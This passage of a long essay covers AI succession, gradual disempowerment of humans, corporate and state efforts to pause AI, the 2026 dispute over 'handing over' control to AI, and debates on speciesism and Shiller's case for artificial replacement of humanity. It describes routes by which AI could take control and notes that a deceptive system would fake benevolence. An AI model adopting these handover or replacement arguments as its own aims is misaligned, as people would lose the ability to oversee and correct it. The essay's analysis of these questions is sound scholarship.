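Sutton's last step suggests machines that compete with people for power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes a slower way people could lose power, which doesn't require any machine to seek it.

Large institutions serve people partly because of voting and law, and partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.

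AI could remove institutions' dependence on people one task at a time. A company that replaces staff with cheaper and better machines will outcompete one that does not, and as machines do more of the work, wages become a smaller share of income. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs healthy, educated citizens less. The paper compares it to states that live on oil and can neglect their people. If machines also do the policing, no soldier has to decide whether to fire on a crowd. In culture, machines that write, recommend and keep people company would increasingly determine which ideas spread, and the ideas that spread best may not be good for people.

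Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People normally use the state to restrain companies, and use argument and protest to restrain the state. If all three come to rely less on people at the same time, people can no longer use one part of society to correct the rest. This could happen without anyone making a bad decision, since each replacement could look like an improvement to whoever made it.

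Oil states also show that the outcome isn't fixed. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. This suggests that people should secure their rights and their share of the proceeds while institutions still need them.

Humans might keep control by owning the machines and live on the profits, just as shareholders already own companies they could not run. However, property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and owners who insist on making decisions themselves may lose business to owners who let the machines decide. Formal authority can also outlast real control, as it has for the British monarch, who still appoints the prime minister but has no real choice about whom to appoint.

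Castro quotes a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that in five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might still sign laws, but they would have no basis for refusing. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks competition already pushes people in this direction. In a remark Mowshowitz quotes, he says that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up speeding up the development of the machines and giving more of themselves to them.

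This account is in one respect stronger than Sutton's, because it requires only that machines do most jobs better and more cheaply than people do, not that intelligence brings power by itself. But like his, it assumes that people will not agree to stop.

### Can companies and states hold back?

Sutton is right that no one authority speaks for humanity, but people can agree on one rule without agreeing on how to run the world. Countries that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case, because those chemicals had affordable substitutes and nobody gained much by cheating, whereas anyone who keeps building AI while others stop may gain a great deal.

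By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were at least calling for caution. In a September essay, Amodei proposed slowing the most advanced research, and Castro reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed more caution during the year. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

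A company racing to build superintelligence chose to wait, which people who think nothing can slow the race would not have predicted. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. They modelled one company's short delay, so their estimate is a poor guide to a long pause that every leading company joined.

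Scott Alexander opposes asking safety-minded companies to stop alone, a policy he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). He wants to leave room for a plan in which the good companies race ahead, use their lead to make the technology safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan, in which America must win because America is good. If every company believes it is the good one, all of them will race.

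In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander has attacked the weakest version of a pause. In the better version, a company stops its most advanced training, moves the staff to alignment work and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow, which limits how much it loses if the pause fails. Irving doesn't claim this would be easy, because the company would have to judge whether rivals were responding from ambiguous evidence about their intentions, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

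Whether such a pause could work depends on what the companies want. If each would rather have everyone stop than keep racing while the others stop, the obstacle is a lack of trust, and one company can help build trust by stopping publicly. If each would rather keep racing while the others stop, it will see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and only outside enforcement will hold anyone back. Teslo told the *New York Times* that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. Her report fits both cases, because in either one the companies would welcome a rule that bound everyone.

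Outside enforcement requires outsiders who can see what is happening. METR returned to Anthropic in the autumn with far more access than it had for its October review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Much of the reasoning is missing from the accompanying report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions may have been justified, but they show how rivalry between companies, which makes outside checks necessary, also makes them harder to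 carry out in public.

Governments had only begun to act. Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. So far he has only called for an agreement, and OpenAI observes in the essay it published that day that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. Always keeping control would also require much more than a pause, something like locking in a lasting rule that humans decide, with the dangers that lock-in brings.

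None of this confirms Sutton's "sure to happen" claim, but it suggests that if humans keep control during the coming decades, they will do so by building institutions that did not exist in 2026.

### If it will happen, should people accept it?

Patel accepted Sutton's four steps and their conclusion, but did not share Sutton's attitude to it. This is consistent, because the argument is a prediction, and accepting it doesn't commit anyone to being glad of the outcome.

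In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, and that people should therefore welcome it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability could at most excuse people for failing to stop AI, since nobody has a duty to prevent what nobody can prevent. It gives no reason for pride, just as certain defeat in a war may make surrender wise but gives a country's citizens no reason to celebrate.

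Inevitability also does not settle which successor to have. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution and the Industrial Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what would replace him. Calling the machines humanity's children would not settle the matter either. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

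Sutton also gave Patel reasons for acceptance that do not depend on the forecast. He thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him open to change. He said most people have no influence over governments or atomic bombs anyway. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future of the universe go the way one wants, since people want different futures and will fight over them. He would rather people focus on their own lives and families.

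The reply to the last of these is that building a superintelligence also imposes a future on everybody, including people who only wanted to be left alone with their families. Sutton seems partly to accept this. Later in the conversation he said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called the point very important. But if succession is inevitable, people's right to refuse it will make no difference. Sutton could reply that succession will happen and that those who bring it about should first win people's consent, though few of his readers would take "inevitable" to include that condition.

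When Sigal Samuel questioned him for her Vox article, Sutton went further and said that the less intelligent should be content to lose. This turns his forecast that the most intelligent will win power into a moral claim, and it derives right from might. By the same reasoning, if the most ruthless were going to win instead, as Hendrycks fears, everyone should be content with that. Less intelligent people should also be content under the rule of cleverer ones, which hardly anybody believes. To defend the remark, Sutton would need a moral argument that intelligence makes a being's rule better and not merely more likely, and that argument would work just as well if succession were avoidable.

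James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital humanities, argues that talk of inevitability serves the people who profit from it. If superintelligence is coming regardless, there is no point in regulating the companies that build it, and the public can only decide how to adapt. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about. An engineer who thinks somebody else will build it has less reason to refuse, and if every engineer thinks this way, somebody will build it. Sutton's prediction that nobody will unify control of AI can also help make itself true. The abstract of his talk advises against "centralized control based on fear/safety", and the prediction becomes more likely to hold as more people follow that advice.

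Dean Ball of OpenAI made a related complaint in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, which he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026). The essay gives his own views, not his employer's. He believes the AI industry has largely accepted that machines will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, though its members do not agree that this would be good. The Harvard Crimson quoted him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Jan Leike of Anthropic has denied that any such consensus exists.

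O'Sullivan's charge is a reason to look closely at who is making a forecast, but a forecast can be true even if its maker profits from it. Companies can also benefit from predicting that people will keep control, because this reassures customers and regulators. In November 2026, several of the companies with most to gain from superintelligence were publicly insisting that people would keep control.

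### The autumn 2026 dispute over handover

The companies insisted on this because critics had begun to accuse them of planning the opposite. In October Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover", which defends handoverism. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, summarises how Alexander distinguishes it from successionism. A successionist wants AI to rule even if that means overriding human interests, and Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes this. A handoverist puts human interests first, but thinks aligned AI in positions of control might serve them best. Alexander finds this plausible and describes five possible arrangements, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". He seems to prefer the fifth, "God".

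Supporters of handing power to AI argue that if a machine shared human aims and judged better than people how to achieve them, people would get less of what they wanted whenever they overruled it. They can add that refusing to hand over power would leave it with the few officials and executives who commanded the machines, rather than with humanity as a whole, and that a benevolent AI might rule better than those few would. A single trusted system could also end the race between companies and countries, which human institutions have so far failed to do.

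Many who accept handover do so out of fear. The man at a large AI company who told Teslo he could see no other future also said superintelligence could no longer be stopped. He thought living under a benevolent machine was still much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but he considers every alternative he has seen either worse or so unstable that it would collapse, except for not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most companies know handover is unwanted, have no better plan, and hope somebody will think of one.

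Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the machine was benevolent. Alexander would wait until people were convinced that it was, but a deceptive system would also try to convince them, and METR had little confidence in the methods available in 2026. Teslo also asks what democracy would mean under such a ruler, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Even a future under a benevolent machine seems to her closer to a dystopia, and she finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

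Her worry about verification would matter less if people could take power back. A government that lets an AI run the power grid but can still switch the AI off has only delegated a task. It has handed over power once nobody can reverse the decision, and any mistake about the AI's character is then permanent. Supporters could propose a trial period, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that it would stay a trial. The longer people leave decisions to machines, the less able they become to make those decisions themselves.

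Zhou (2026) would object even to a machine aligned as well as possible. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* argues that no person or group has a single will for a machine to carry out. Each is a coalition of competing wills, and the conflict between them is often productive. A permanent peace would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Zhou wanted the sentence "I do not consent" on the record. Alexander might answer that every government overrules some of its citizens. But people who lose an election can try to win the next one, which they could not do under a permanent ruler.

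On 25 November the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humans should let superintelligent systems make some of their decisions, a step that critics thought could lead to forfeiting free will. Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, which might make decisions faster but would still be wrong. Amodei also accused Axios, Castro explains, of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He thought rival executives who praised "human control and agency" were doing "vibes-based commercial and political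 positioning", since they were building much the same products. Earlier that month, Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Some of the evidence is public. Amodei once named the Culture, the civilisation run by benevolent AI Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future. According to Parekh, the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff". A 2023 company slide that came to light in litigation described the vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

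Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds the disavowal consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, and he doubts that the slide ever received full corporate approval. Brown's expectation and an old slide are weak evidence of what Amodei himself wants. His fondness for the Culture is somewhat better evidence, though people can admire a fictional society without intending to create one like it.

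Even if Amodei's denial is sincere, its wording may still permit some handovers. A rule that AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes would forbid a company to hand over the world by itself, but would not obviously forbid an electorate to vote for handover. His demand that society never give up self-determination seems to rule that out too, unless a free vote to give it up counts as an exercise of it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that the real conflict comes earlier, because nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people and nobody would if asked.

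Nobody knows how many people in the field favour handover. Teslo estimates that some version of the view is held by 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and by a larger share of people in core roles at the companies. Her estimate comes from conversations, not a survey, and combines people who welcome handover with people who are resigned to it. On Alexander's definition, both groups still put human interests first, so a person could believe that only humans matter and want a machine to rule the world for humanity's sake.

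## Is it wrong to count only human welfare?

Whoever ends up running the world, humans or machines, will have to decide whose good to serve. Philosophers criticized the view that only human welfare counts long before computers existed, mostly on behalf of animals. People who argue for machine successors have borrowed their arguments.

### The point of view of the universe

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a sensible person values an hour of happiness next year as much as an hour today, apart from its being less certain, because both belong to the same life. He then treated the lives of all humans, or all sentient beings (those that can feel), as parts of a larger whole in the same way. From "the point of view" of the universe, he wrote, one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one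 case. He also thought a rational being should aim at good in general, not just one part of it. It follows that people should care about anyone else's good as much as their own.

Sidgwick softened this in practice, because he thought people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them. But he made no exception for species, since it seemed to him "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any being that can feel it.

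A century later the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the argument famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he called its conclusion the equal consideration of interests. Applied to pain, it runs:

1. Pain is bad because of how it feels to the one who has it.
2. Two pains can feel equally bad even if the sufferers belong to different species.
3. Species in itself adds nothing to how bad a pain is.
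4. So equal pains are equally bad, whoever has them.
5. People should give equal weight to things that are equally bad.

We can give animals' interests equal weight and still treat animals differently from humans. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote does not wrong it. Singer also accepts that death can harm a human more than it harms a mouse, since humans have plans for the future. He objects to discounting a similar interest "merely because" its owner is not human (*Why Speciesism is Wrong*), and he compares this with racism and sexism. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" for it in 1970.

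Critics usually reject either step 3 or step 5. If persons have a higher moral standing than animals, the same pain might matter more in a person, and step 3 is false. Parents who put their own children first reject step 5, but they can still think a stranger's death is just as bad. Bernard Williams, who rejected the universe's point of view as a basis for ethics, openly defended a preference for humans.

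None of these critics has to say that an animal's pain counts for nothing, which is what human-only value requires. Immanuel Kant came closest, since he thought cruelty to a dog was wrong because it makes a person harder towards people. This lets a believer in human-only value support laws against cruelty, but it is an odd account of why cruelty is wrong. If the last human alive tortured a dog, no other people would be at risk, yet the dog would suffer just as much. Kant could answer that the torturer still degrades himself. But it is hard to see why hurting a dog should degrade anyone if the dog's pain doesn't matter.

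### Humans who lack the special capacities

People who rank humans above animals often cite human abilities such as reasoning, speaking and taking responsibility for one's actions. But newborn babies have none of these abilities, some people with severe cognitive disabilities never develop them, and some animals reason better than these humans do. Almost everyone believes that these humans' pain matters fully. If they are right, pain can matter fully without these abilities, and an animal's lack of them is no reason to discount its pain.

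One could also logically conclude that humans who lack the capacity matter less. The argument is persuasive because most people are surer that a disabled child's pain matters than that a pig's does not. Defenders of human status can say that babies will acquire the capacity later, but this doesn't cover humans who never will. They can also say that disabled people have families who love them, but a disabled orphan's pain matters too.

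The American philosopher Shelly Kagan had long found Singer's charge compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he offers a more ingenious defence, arguing that most people are not speciesists at all. In a lecture described in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, he used the example of Superman, who belongs to another species. Nobody thinks Superman matters less for that reason. Kagan argues that people give special weight to persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. One reader of the blog objected that Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like a human, so people's sympathy for him proves little.

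To include humans who are not persons, Kagan adds that a being can have higher status because it could have been a person. A woman whose brain was damaged in infancy could have been a person, but a mouse could not. He calls this view modal personism ("modal" refers to what is possible) and says he is not confident that anyone can defend it adequately.

Kagan also accuses Singer of relying on an intuition of his own. A plant has an interest in getting water, Kagan says, but Singer ignores it because plants can't feel. If Singer can exclude plants by intuition, a speciesist can exclude animals in the same way. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, replies that plants may be like cars, which people can damage but not harm. This answers Kagan's charge, but only if a life without feeling can't go well or badly for the one who lives it, which some philosophers deny.

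DeGrazia then asks why it should matter what a being could have been. Fans may regret a football kicker's near miss more than a wild one, but neither scores any points. DeGrazia also imagines two infants born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. If nobody could have existed with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person. Modal personism would therefore give the two infants different status, although neither will ever experience anything.

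McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, doubts that the view covers most of the humans it was meant to protect. He argues that people are essentially conscious minds, so a body that never supported consciousness was never someone who could have become a person. In most cases of severe cognitive impairment, he says, the damage comes before consciousness begins. He concedes that this account of identity is controversial, but his other objection doesn't depend on it. If it matters that a being could once have become a person, it should matter at least as much that a being still can. The interests of a late foetus might then count for more than those of a disabled adult with similar capacities, which few people would accept.

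Any view that makes persons' pain count for more also faces a simpler objection. Being a person may entitle someone to a vote or to politeness, but it doesn't make a headache hurt more. The Practical Ethics post argues that the only thing that matters about suffering is how unpleasant it is, so favouring persons here is as objectionable as favouring a species. Lloyd adds, in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, that people's intuitions support Kagan's ranking less than they seem to. Even with this ranking, as DeGrazia notes, Kagan thinks most of the harm that people do to animals is unjustified.

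Other defenders of human status appeal to rational nature. In the Kantian version, beings that can act on reasons have a dignity that forbids others to use them merely as tools. To include humans who can't reason, some philosophers base this dignity on the kind of being someone is, not on individual abilities. A human who can't reason still belongs to a rational kind, just as a dog that has lost a leg still belongs to a four-legged kind. But it is unclear why an individual's moral status should depend on what others of its kind can do. If one chimpanzee learned to reason and talk, hardly anyone would refuse it respect because other chimpanzees can't.

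### From species to material

If species doesn't matter in itself, perhaps the material a mind is made of doesn't either. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if one is made of silicon and the other of flesh. They say the same about beings that differ only in how they came to exist, for instance in a womb or a factory. Bostrom had already compared "carbon-chauvinism" with racism in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001).

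This principle applies only when the difference in material doesn't affect function or experience. It doesn't settle whether machines can be conscious, so a person who thinks that silicon can never feel anything can accept the principle and still give machines no moral weight.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue for the same conclusion. They hold that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain it. They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, and that an AI could in principle match humans in all of these. They add that people would probably owe such an AI more than a human stranger, because its makers would be responsible for its existence and largely for its character, much as parents are for a child's.

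Most accounts of human status that try to improve on bare species membership would also admit such an AI. Kagan's clearly would, because it counts a self-conscious, rational machine as a person, and he has no more reason to exclude it than to exclude Superman. His view might even raise the status of much simpler machines. McMahan and DeGrazia both point out that if gene therapy could one day turn a dog into a person, the dog would already be something that could become one. Such upgrades could be routine for software, so a simple AI that could feel might outrank an ordinary dog, unless the upgrade would replace it with a new individual instead of improving the existing one.

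In his later work, Kagan lets status rise with a being's capacities for well-being and for agency. That puts humans above dogs, but it could also put a sufficiently capable machine above humans. To avoid ranking machines above humans, a defender of human status can treat personhood as a threshold, so that everyone who crosses it counts equally, however far past it they are. John Rawls used the example of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the centre. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, asks what could justify such a threshold, since reasoning ability varies among humans as well. A defender of human equality needs an answer anyway, and a good one would also rule out giving cleverer machines extra weight.

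Kant's account applies to every rational being, not only to humans. It might include a machine that acted on reasons but felt nothing, which Singer's argument would exclude. It is less clear whether accounts based on kinds extend beyond humans. If a kind is rational because its normal members reason, a line of AI systems could qualify. A defender can reply that only living things have natures in the required sense, but would then have to explain why being alive matters so much.

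Bare species would exclude all machines, but it would exclude Neanderthals too.

### How people react to robots that seem human

Many of these arguments rely on intuitions about who matters, so it helps to know what shapes those intuitions. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on robots that seem entirely human. In four of them, participants saw a picture of a person, and some were told that it was a human and others that it was an advanced robot. The table gives average scores out of ten. Three of the four experiments also had a third group, which the totals include.

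| What participants rated | Participants | Told "human" | Told "robot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with meeting it | 204 | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| Comfort with shopping at its pharmacy | 301 | 9.11 | 5.35 |
| Whether it had consciousness and a soul | 301 | 8.60 | 1.68 |
| Its service in a health shop | 201 | 6.83 | 5.27 |
| Whether it had consciousness, a soul, empathy and a sense of meaning | 201 | 7.01 | 1.72 |
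| Its service in a later shop experiment | 610 | 6.44 | 5.67 |

Labelling the worker a human or a robot modestly affected how people rated the service, but greatly affected whether they thought the worker could feel anything. In the largest experiment, a third group first rated the worker believing it was human. After they learned it was a robot, their ratings ended up at 5.53, about the same as those of people who had known from the start.

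The researchers had also measured participants' prejudice against robots two days earlier. The 65% with higher prejudice scores rated the robot's service 1.27 points lower than the human's, while the others' ratings did not differ significantly. One item on the prejudice scale was "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". That weakens this result as evidence of prejudice, because people who agreed with the item could be expected to prefer the human.

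Another experiment suggests that beliefs about minds also matter. The researchers showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Belief that robots could be conscious averaged 6.36 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. People who saw the first video were also more comfortable shopping where a robot worked (5.11 versus 3.88). If people cared only about species, a lecture on consciousness should not have made them more comfortable.

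The final experiment comes closest to a test of moral judgement. The researchers described a robot that was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human, and told some of the 519 participants that such robots worked in radioactive mines until the damage killed them. This group rated the robot's ability to understand harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 in a second group that heard nothing about mines. Their moral concern for it was 35, compared with 51. A third group heard that the robots eventually wore out and died naturally, and answered much like the second group.

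The mine experiment is good evidence that people rate a being's mind lower when they have a use for that being, because a robot's job is no evidence about its mind. Earlier studies found the same with animals that people eat. De Freitas and colleagues go further and conclude that people "do not rationally attribute capabilities" to humanlike robots, but the other experiments don't establish this. The researchers told participants that the robots were indistinguishable from humans, but explained this mostly through looks, movement, conversation and work. Someone can believe all of that and still doubt that the robot feels anything. If they are wrong, they have made a factual mistake about consciousness, which doesn't necessarily show a preference for their own kind. People can also feel uneasy about a robot pharmacist without thinking that its pain doesn't matter.

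The results also raise doubts about Kagan's claim that most people care about persons, whatever their species. A robot with a mind just like a human's would be a person, yet average concern for it was only 51 out of 100 even without the mines. But that experiment had no human comparison group, and some participants may not have believed the description.

Proof of bias would mean that people should trust their intuitions about robots less, especially when they profit from the robots' work. It would not show that robots matter as much as humans, just as proof that a jury was biased does not show that the defendant was innocent.

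### How much does a hen's pain weigh?

Equal consideration means giving equal pains equal weight, but we need some other way to judge which pains are equal. Sidgwick assumed that people could at least roughly compare the intensity of any two feelings. He admitted that comparing human and animal feelings was "still more obscure" than comparing two people's feelings, but pointed out that anyone who takes animals into account has the same problem.

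A species-neutral measure has to take account of how long a feeling lasts, how intense it is, and how strong the creature's feelings can get. A simple version, with a term for moral status added, is:

weight = s × r × f × t

Here t is the duration in hours, and f is the intensity as a fraction of the strongest feeling the creature can have. The range, r, is the strength of that strongest feeling relative to a human's, so r is 1 for humans. The last term, s, is moral status. Singer would set s at 1 for every being that can feel, whereas Kagan would give animals a lower s than persons. If only human welfare counts, s is 0 for all other beings.

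Suppose a charity can use the same money to spare either one person 100 hours of pain at half the human maximum or one hen 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, at half the hen's maximum. If s is 1 for both, the person's relief is worth 50 and the hen's is worth 1,000r. Helping the hen does 20 times as much good if a hen can feel as strongly as a human (r = 1), and the same amount of good if r is 0.05. A hen has roughly 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If the range of feeling were proportional to neuron count, r would be about 0.0026, and helping the person would do about 19 times as much good.

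Nobody knows whether an animal's number of neurons is related to how strong its pain can be. An animal that can't reason about danger might even need stronger pain to keep away from it. Two people who both accept Singer's principle could therefore disagree completely about where the money should go. It would be speciesist to lower s because the animal is a hen, but not to give the hen a low r because of evidence about its brain.

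Machines make the comparison even harder. A machine that felt nothing would have an r of 0, but engineers might be able to build one with far stronger feelings than any human's. Duration is uncertain too, because a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain might experience a thousand hours in one hour of clock time. Nobody can yet measure either quantity, so nobody can say how much good a single successor's life would hold.

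### Counting others without making way for them

Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk shows how easily people move from asking who counts to asking who should survive. Musk described it under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that the two men discussed AI in 2015 and that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist". According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. This is only Musk's account, given in a case about why OpenAI was founded.

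Musk in effect accepted the charge of speciesism by saying that he cared about humans more than AI, though he didn't need to. Someone who gave humans and machines equal weight would still be horrified by the killing of eight billion people, most of whom want to live. To think that outcome acceptable, Page would have needed a further belief that doesn't follow from rejecting speciesism, such as that the AI's future would be good enough to make up for the deaths.

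Someone can believe that a being's material makes no difference to its moral status and still protect the people who already exist, as Bostrom's 2001 principles do. After rejecting carbon-chauvinism, Bostrom distinguishes actual beings from potential ones, who will never exist unless somebody creates them. He writes that the interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new beings, and that people should not create beings they expect to harm those interests. On these principles, a conscious machine would have full moral status once it existed, but its makers could have had a duty not to build it.

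Moral status also doesn't confer a right to rule. Children matter as much as adults, but nobody thinks they should run the country. If animals matter morally in their own right, as Sidgwick, Singer and Kagan all believe, then the view that only human welfare counts is already false, whatever happens with AI. But humans could still rule as trustees for other beings.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that humans should give a being some moral consideration if there is a realistic chance that it matters, which could bring in insects and future AI systems. He rejects the assumption that humans should always come first, since nonhumans may matter more in total. But he addresses his demands to humans, whose power over other beings gives them responsibilities.

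A successionist could answer that humans have had that power for a long time and have used it badly. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. If a government treated humans like this, few would defend its right to stay in office. This is a serious argument against unlimited human control, but it could justify handing over power only if a better ruler were available. A machine that served only human interests would not be enough, because it would close the sheds only if doing so served those interests.

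## Would impartial concern for welfare favour replacing humans?

Giving a machine's pain the same weight as a person's is no reason to build the machine, or to remove the person. To get from impartiality to replacement, a successionist has to add three claims:

1. Creating new happy beings makes the world better, just as making existing beings happier does. The best-known theory with this consequence is the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, however many beings share it.
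2. Successors would get more welfare out of the same resources than humans do, because their lives would be better or cheaper.
3. Humans and successors would compete for those resources, so that keeping humans would mean having fewer successors.

Suppose the world has R units of resources. Each unit yields h units of welfare if humans use it and d if successors do, and humans receive a share x. Total welfare is then:

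W = R[xh + (1 − x)d]

If d is greater than h, total welfare falls steadily as the human share rises, so it is highest when humans get nothing. If humans and their successors did not compete for resources, a believer in the total view would want both. Settling other planets would not end the competition, because any star that warms a human colony could power computers instead.

### Derek Shiller's case for replacement

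*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the fullest argument of this kind. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, not to be happy, so he thinks a designer could do much better.

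His moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who those future beings are. The argument then runs:

1. Human lives are far from the best lives possible.
2. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better and who use resources more efficiently.
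3. Resources are finite, so whatever supports humans could support these beings instead.
4. The switch would benefit future generations greatly and cost present people comparatively little.
5. So people should let humanity die out and leave its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty and allows that people may have a right to have children anyway. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life on Earth, which would end suffering in the wild.

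To support his moral premise, Shiller compares it with the claim, which few people reject, that it is wrong to gain a little if future generations lose far more as a result. Polluters can't excuse themselves by saying that their pollution changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so that its victims owe it their existence. But if different choices produce different people, no choice makes any particular future person worse off, and we can only compare how well off people will be under each choice. Shiller sees no good reason why it should be wrong to lower the welfare of future people but optional to raise it.

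The pollution may instead be wrong because each generation owes the next a decent life, though not the best life possible. Parents who have a healthy, happy child do nothing wrong even if they could have had a happier one. On this view, a human future is acceptable if it is good enough. Shiller could reply that it would still be wrong to turn a splendid future into a merely decent one for a trivial gain. Many people would agree, but giving up all human descendants is not a trivial sacrifice.

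Step 4 is therefore more doubtful than it looks. Many people want grandchildren, and much of their work assumes that later humans will benefit from it. A researcher looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease would have less reason to go on if there were going to be no humans after the next generation. Shiller's principle supports replacement only when it would do comparatively little harm to present people, so widespread unhappiness at the prospect would count against replacement.

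Shiller himself answers three objections. The first is that imperfections make human lives deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that we should perfect humans rather than replace them. He thinks that starting from scratch would probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that successors could in any case keep "a token number" of humans in small communities.

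The bioethicist Jon Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, examines a parallel argument for letting genetically enhanced posthumans replace humanity. He accepts that strict impartial beneficence would lead to replacement, but points out that large parts of the population would probably refuse, which would make the transition long and difficult. Such refusal is a serious problem for Shiller, who rules out force. If 99% of people agreed to have no children, the remaining 1% could grow back to eight billion in about 460 years at a growth rate of 1% a year, provided that their descendants also kept having children.

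Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, reject replacement in ordinary circumstances because they think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. But the successors Shiller describes would also be sentient, conscious and rational, so those properties give no reason to prefer humans.

Shiller admits that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could know whether such minds had been created. He thinks this response is reasonable but precarious, since later discoveries might prove it wrong. Readers could also hold that something in humans is irreplaceable, or that people owe little to future generations, a position he calls extreme. He ends by saying that people need only have "the grace to step out of the way".

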